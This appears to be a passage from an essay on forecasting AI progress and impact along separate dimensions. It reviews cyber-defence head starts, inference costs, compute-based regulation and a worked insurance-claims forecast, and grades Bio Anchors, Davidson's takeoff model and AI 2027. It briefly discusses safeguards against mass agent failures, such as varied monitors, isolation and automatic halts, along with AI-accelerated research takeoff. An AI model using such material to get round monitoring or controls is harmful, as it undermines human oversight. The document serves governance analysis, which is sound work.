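Wide access helps defenders too. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July attack. A hosted model may refuse to analyse malicious code because it cannot easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Open weights are also available to hospitals, schools and small software projects that no developer would choose for an early-access programme.

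Frontier models have already helped defenders find many flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says even the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities in the browser. Mozilla ran many searches in parallel, each on a different file, but says finding flaws was not enough on its own. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Much of that increase may be good news, since someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it.

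Similar models probably find many of the same flaws, which makes it more valuable for defenders to get a model before attackers have a similar one. If defenders find and fix 90 of the 100 flaws that the attackers' model could find, attackers have ten left. The early search would hardly help if the two models found unrelated flaws. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so defenders had about four months. AISI found that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so this gap is near the short end of that range.

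The head start protects only people who install the fixes. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital scanner or home router may run the old software for years. Wide access keeps helping attackers break into such machines long after it has stopped helping manufacturers secure them.

### Whether expensive inference buys time

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argued that costly inference could slow the spread of dangerous abilities. Developers could run fewer copies of each new model, and the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers. That would give researchers and governments time to study these systems before they had large effects. Thieves would also gain less from stealing a model's weights, since they would still have to pay for inference. Open-weight models would become less useful and less dangerous for the same reason.

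This delay is short because falling prices would probably offset even a hundredfold increase in cost within three years. Competition and better software can therefore remove the protection it provides without anyone deciding to. That could happen even sooner if developers use long, expensive reasoning to produce training data for the next model, which may then reach the same answers with much less reasoning.

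Ord also makes an exception for people who need a model to succeed at only a few tasks, such as obtaining information for a biological or chemical weapon. They can pay a lot for each task, and inference scaling lets more models reach the required level. The exception may also cover much serious hacking, because an attacker can use one exploit against many victims. If the Firefox exploits had cost $100,000 each, small-time criminals might have had to wait, but governments and large criminal groups could have paid.

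High inference costs protect more against harms that require running a model constantly, such as personalized fraud aimed at millions of people, than against harms that require only one success. They also give society more time to prepare for millions of AI workers than for a single dangerous discovery.

### Matching safeguards to risks

Each safeguard works best against a particular kind of growth:

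| Dimension | Main risk | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can do harm that was impossible before | Tests during development, and a pause until safeguards are ready |
| Cost | Known attacks become common | Faster software updates, and detection of misuse across accounts |
| Number of instances | Rare failures happen daily, and agents can coordinate | Isolation between agents, varied monitors, and gradual launches |
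| Serial speed | Damage outruns human response | Automatic detection and halts, and delays before irreversible actions |
| Availability | Nobody can withdraw the model | Early access for defenders, and stricter tests before publishing weights |

Gradual launches are especially useful against shared weaknesses. In the earlier example, a common trigger made 50,000 of 50 million agents fail on the same day. If the developer had first given the new version to 1% of the agents, and the trigger had appeared during that trial, only 500 would have failed. But the trial has to last long enough for the trigger to appear, and it would probably be too short if the launch reached every agent within a week.

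Laws often use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. The EU's AI Act applies extra requirements to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10^26, and California's law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Regulators can apply a compute threshold before a model is finished, when nobody can yet test its abilities. This approach worked reasonably well while the most capable models were also the ones trained with the most compute.

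Inference scaling weakens that connection. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute can improve results as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 3 to 10. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, could then perform like one trained with 1.5 to 5 times the threshold. The gains often level off after inference has grown a few hundredfold or more, so this can't turn every small model into a frontier model.

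Better training methods create another gap in rules based on training compute. Even if the compute needed for a given ability falls only threefold a year, a developer could match a model at the EU threshold a year later with a third of the compute. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models each year, while a threshold that rises with the frontier exempts models with older abilities just as those abilities become cheap and widely available.

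OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, depends on compute thresholds, while its *Preparedness Framework* uses ability tests instead. These tests can identify a dangerous model that used little training compute, but like compute thresholds, they mostly assess a model once, before its use has grown.

After training a model, a company can raise the number of copies from 1,000 to 50 million, or make each copy ten times faster, without using any more training compute. In the earlier example, that increase in copies would raise the rate of serious failures from one every 1,000 days to 50 a day. A regulator would notice the change only if it received regular reports on how many agents a company runs, how fast they act and how often they fail.

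## Making a forecast that keeps the dimensions apart

The question "When will AI assess insurance claims?" has several correct answers, because a model may assess one claim in a demonstration years before an ordinary insurer can use it for all its claims. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that looked into grading old long-range forecasts, warns that vague wording can make a forecast impossible to judge.

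A checkable version of the question is longer: on what date will an AI system assess motor-insurance claims correctly 95% of the time, for less than $500 a claim including checking, at a rate of two million claims a year, through a service that any American insurer may buy? This version specifies the ability, reliability, cost, quantity and access. The forecaster should also say who decides what counts as correct, such as senior assessors who audit a random sample.

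A forecast should state ability and cost together, because a task has no price until some model can do it well enough. METR (2026) describes a measure that does this, the lowest spending at which a model reaches a fixed score. The measure has no finite value for a model that never reaches that score. A price trend for 95% reliability therefore starts when a model first achieves it, however cheap earlier failed attempts were.

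Some forecasters combine several conditions into one milestone. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the job of the best human researcher, do it faster, and run cheaply enough for many copies to be used. The definition is clear, but if the milestone comes late, the date alone won't show whether ability, speed or cost was the cause, so it helps to forecast each separately as well.

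Outsiders can sometimes make a vague forecast precise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives a precise version of Anthropic's prediction, describes what the preceding months would have to look like, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. It adds that intermediate predictions from Anthropic would have helped, because people could have checked them sooner.

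### The latest of several dates

An insurer can't hand over its claims until every condition holds, so the date of the full effect is the latest of several dates:

date of impact = latest of (ability at the required reliability, acceptable cost, enough capacity, access)

Some tasks also depend on conditions other than AI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points out that the drugs that will complete clinical trials and win approval by 2030 are already in development. Under current rules, better AI for drug discovery is therefore unlikely to bring a new drug to market by then, however cheap and plentiful the AI becomes.

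The rule is easy to misapply when the dates are uncertain. Suppose three conditions each have an even chance of being met by the end of 2028. The chance that all three are met by then is 12.5% if they are independent, and 50% if they are always met at the same time. The median date for the full effect is therefore usually later than the latest of the median dates for the individual conditions.

In practice, the dates are correlated, mostly because they share causes. Better algorithms make each task cheaper and let the same chips do more of them, while a chip shortage raises prices and limits how many tasks can be done. Other causes widen the gaps between dates. Letting a model reason for longer can bring forward the date when it can do a task, but delay the dates when the task is affordable and there is enough computing capacity for it. A model that becomes dangerously good at hacking may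 reach the public later than a weaker one would have.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that a laboratory's model first assesses claims with 95% reliability at a cost of $5,000 each, when a human assessor costs $500. Call this month zero. The price has to fall tenfold, which takes

years to parity = ln(5,000 / 500) / ln(yearly fall in price)

If the model's cost falls 13-fold a year, the average rate Roodman found for benchmark scores, parity takes about 11 months. At 4.7-fold a year, the rate for open-weight models on a mathematics test, it takes about 18 months. These times leave out the cost of checking. If a person must spend $100 checking each claim, the model has to cost less than $400, and the times rise to 12 and 20 months.

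Now suppose that two million claims a year would need 20 times the computing capacity currently available for this work. If that capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity for agent work recently did, a 20-fold increase takes ln(20) / ln(4.6), or about two years. Insurers would get access to the model sooner. If its public release comes four months after its announcement, as o3's did, any insurer can buy the service from month four. An insurer that must run the model on its own hardware might wait another eight months for an open-weight equivalent. In either case, capacity is the last condition to be met, so the forecast is month 24.

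Two years is too long, however, if each claim needs less computation over time. With algorithms improving about 3.3-fold a year, capacity measured in claims would grow about 15-fold a year and reach 20 times its starting level in about 13 months.

Multiplying the growth in hardware by the whole 13-fold fall in price would be a mistake. It gives 60-fold growth a year and a date of month nine. But part of the fall in price comes from thinner profit margins, which don't free any chips, and part comes from cheaper chips, which the 4.6-fold growth in hardware already takes into account. The forecaster should also check how the figure of 20 times was calculated. If it already assumes next year's more efficient model, applying the 3.3-fold gain would count that gain twice.

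With this correction, the price trend determines which condition is met last. If prices fall 13-fold a year, insurers reach cost parity in month 11 but don't have enough capacity until month 13. If prices fall 4.7-fold a year, there is enough capacity in month 13, but the work costs too much until month 18.

The point values hide a lot of uncertainty:

| Condition | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
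| AI costs no more than a person | 7 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| Capacity for two million claims a year | 10 months | 13 months | 24 months |

The fast case for cost uses the steeper fall that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores. The fast case for capacity assumes the work needs only ten times present capacity. In the slow case, developers use all their efficiency gains for longer reasoning, so each claim still needs as much computation as at the start.

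The three cases for each condition give nine combinations, which are equally likely if the cases are equally likely and the two conditions are independent. The later of the two dates then ranges from month 10 to month 24, with a median of month 18. If the two conditions always progress at matching speeds, the median is month 13. A reasonable summary is "about 13 to 18 months, and quite possibly two years". It could take longer still. *AI in 2030* projected that installed chip capacity would grow only 2.3-fold a year, and at that rate, without efficiency gains, the capacity condition would take 43 months to meet.

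Part of the effect comes before the last date. When cost reaches parity in month 11, there is enough hardware for about 20% of claims if computation per claim has not changed, and about 60% if efficiency has improved as in the middle case. Insurers would probably start with the claims most expensive to assess by hand.

A forecast's starting date needs as much care as its rates. A laboratory might announce success when its model gets only half of the claims right. If an agent's risk of failure falls during a task, with κ at 0.7, going from 50% to 95% reliability requires a time horizon about 41 times as long. That takes 16 months if the horizon doubles every three months, and more than three years if it doubles every seven. A forecast that counted from the announcement would be too early by that amount, even if its estimates of price and capacity were perfect.

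### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) used the computation needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) to forecast when it would arrive, where AGI means AI that can do people's cognitive work in general. Cotra made several guesses at the amount needed, most of them based on the human brain or biological evolution. She then projected the growth of developers' physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms, which is called effective compute. Her median date for AGI was in the 2050s.

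Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) compared her inputs with the actual figures. Her projections for spending and the price of computation were close, but she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that compounds to 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold.

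The algorithmic estimate came mainly from one study of how little compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. AlexNet's performance was easy to match by then, and efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. This input turned out to matter most, though Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on the other main parts of her model.

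*Astral Codex Ten* concludes that her method was sound and that one bad input ruined her predicted date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that she got this badly wrong. The growth rates are easier to check than that estimate, because nobody can measure how much computation AGI needs until someone trains one. So the record supports how she projected inputs, but it can't yet show that the brain was a good guide to the computation required.

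Her calculation estimates when a single model would reach a given level of ability. To forecast when AGI would change the labour market, a reader would also have needed to know what it would cost to run, how many copies would run and on what terms people could use it.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model replaced the single threshold with a gradual rise in the share of tasks that AI can do, and let AI speed up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. The original model put full automation at around 2040.

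His inputs had the same weakness as Cotra's. *Takeoff speeds update* found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. Correcting the growth rates alone moved the forecast for full automation to late 2034. Also assuming that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks brought it to around 2030. The move to 2034 is better supported than the further move to 2030, because the growth rates rest on measurements while the automation assumption is largely a judgement.

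The updated model also gave dates for the stages before full automation. In its central scenario, AI could automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and at least 20% by the end of 2026. Anthropic found that AI completed 1% of its research on its own in March 2026 and 26% in August. By that measure, the first stage looks late and the second on schedule. But the scenario is about what AI could do, and in early 2026 AI may have been able to do a good deal of research that nobody had yet handed over to it.

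### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave separate figures for more of the dimensions than either earlier forecast. In March 2027 of its scenario, a fictional leading company runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any person. Together they equal 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast. Yet the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research. A forecaster who multiplied 50,000 by 30 to estimate the gain in research speed would overstate it by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

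The forecast is specific enough for its authors to grade. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the forecast's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

| Dimension | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
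| Capability | 85% on a software-repair benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Cost | A version of the leading model ten times cheaper, in late 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, slightly weaker than Sol and roughly 25 times cheaper per attempt, in July 2026 |
| World computing power | Growth of 2.25-fold a year | 2.6-fold in one recent year |
| Number and speed of research agents | 300,000 at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 | Not yet due |
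| Availability | The leading company withholds its best model from January 2027 | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders from April 2026 |
| Revenue | $18 billion a year for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |

The capability result depends on the measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's 80% time horizon was growing at almost exactly the pace they had meant to forecast, but only two-thirds as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

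At the forecast speed, AI 2027's 300,000 research agents would write about 6 trillion tokens a day. That is between a third and 60% of what researchers estimate OpenAI can produce for all purposes, yet AI 2027's compute forecast allocates only 6% of the company's computing power to these agents. The forecast assumes that specialised chips, designed in-house, would run models much faster. Without those chips, 300,000 agents in early 2027 looks too high, though models differ in size and a token from one can take far more computation than a token from another.

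The forecast dates have since moved in both directions. At publication, the forecasters' most likely year for a superhuman coder was 2027, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2030. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a similar but somewhat weaker milestone, was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher, a stronger milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

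METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance.

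When an outcome that had a 4% chance occurs, the model may have been wrong, the new evidence may be wrong, or something unlikely may have happened. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. If AI accounts for the same share of the change, its contribution is between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. The low end would be much less surprising and a weaker reason to expect the milestone in 2027. Outsiders can't narrow the range much without the evidence that Anthropic removed from the report. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and it covers one milestone inside a laboratory, not when anyone else could use such a system.

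### Errors that recur

Forecasters often treat a trend in AI's capabilities as if it showed when AI will be adopted. *Takeoff speeds update* gave a scenario for the end of 2026 that included both a figure for research automation and mass layoffs in certain industries. The figure was close to what Anthropic later reported, but American data up to early 2026 show no connection between an industry's exposure to AI and its job losses. The layoffs may still come, but when depends on cost, checking and employers' decisions, which the compute trend does not measure.

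A price trend is an equally poor guide to spending, because spending also depends on how fast use grows. Partly for this reason, revenue forecasts have missed in both directions. In a survey about 2025, forecasters predicted only about half of the leading companies' actual revenue. But a two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, found revenue well below the $100 billion a year he had sketched. The most generous count it cites was about $60 billion.

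A forecast can also extend a growth rate past the point where the causes of that growth could continue. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolated the leading companies' revenue from about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which is close to the world's present yearly output. It gave this calculation some weight but warned that revenue trends change all the time. Extrapolating from a short record is riskier still. Epoch AI reported that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Four such quarters would mean 16-fold growth, but a single quarter is too little evidence to assume that.

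Extrapolating a trend works best when the measure is already moving. In the survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, by 20 points. A measure stuck near zero gives much less warning. In 2025, *AI in 2030* gave proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which AI had not yet shown much improvement. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. A success rate can stay at zero while AI gets closer to being able to do the task, so a score that stays at zero is weak evidence that the task is far off.

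Readers can also mistake the most likely date for the median. An event can come many more years after its most likely date than before it, which makes the median later. Many people took the title of *AI 2027* as a median forecast, and in November 2025 *AI 2027* added a note to correct this. A forecast that gave the 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each condition would have been harder to misread and easier to grade later.
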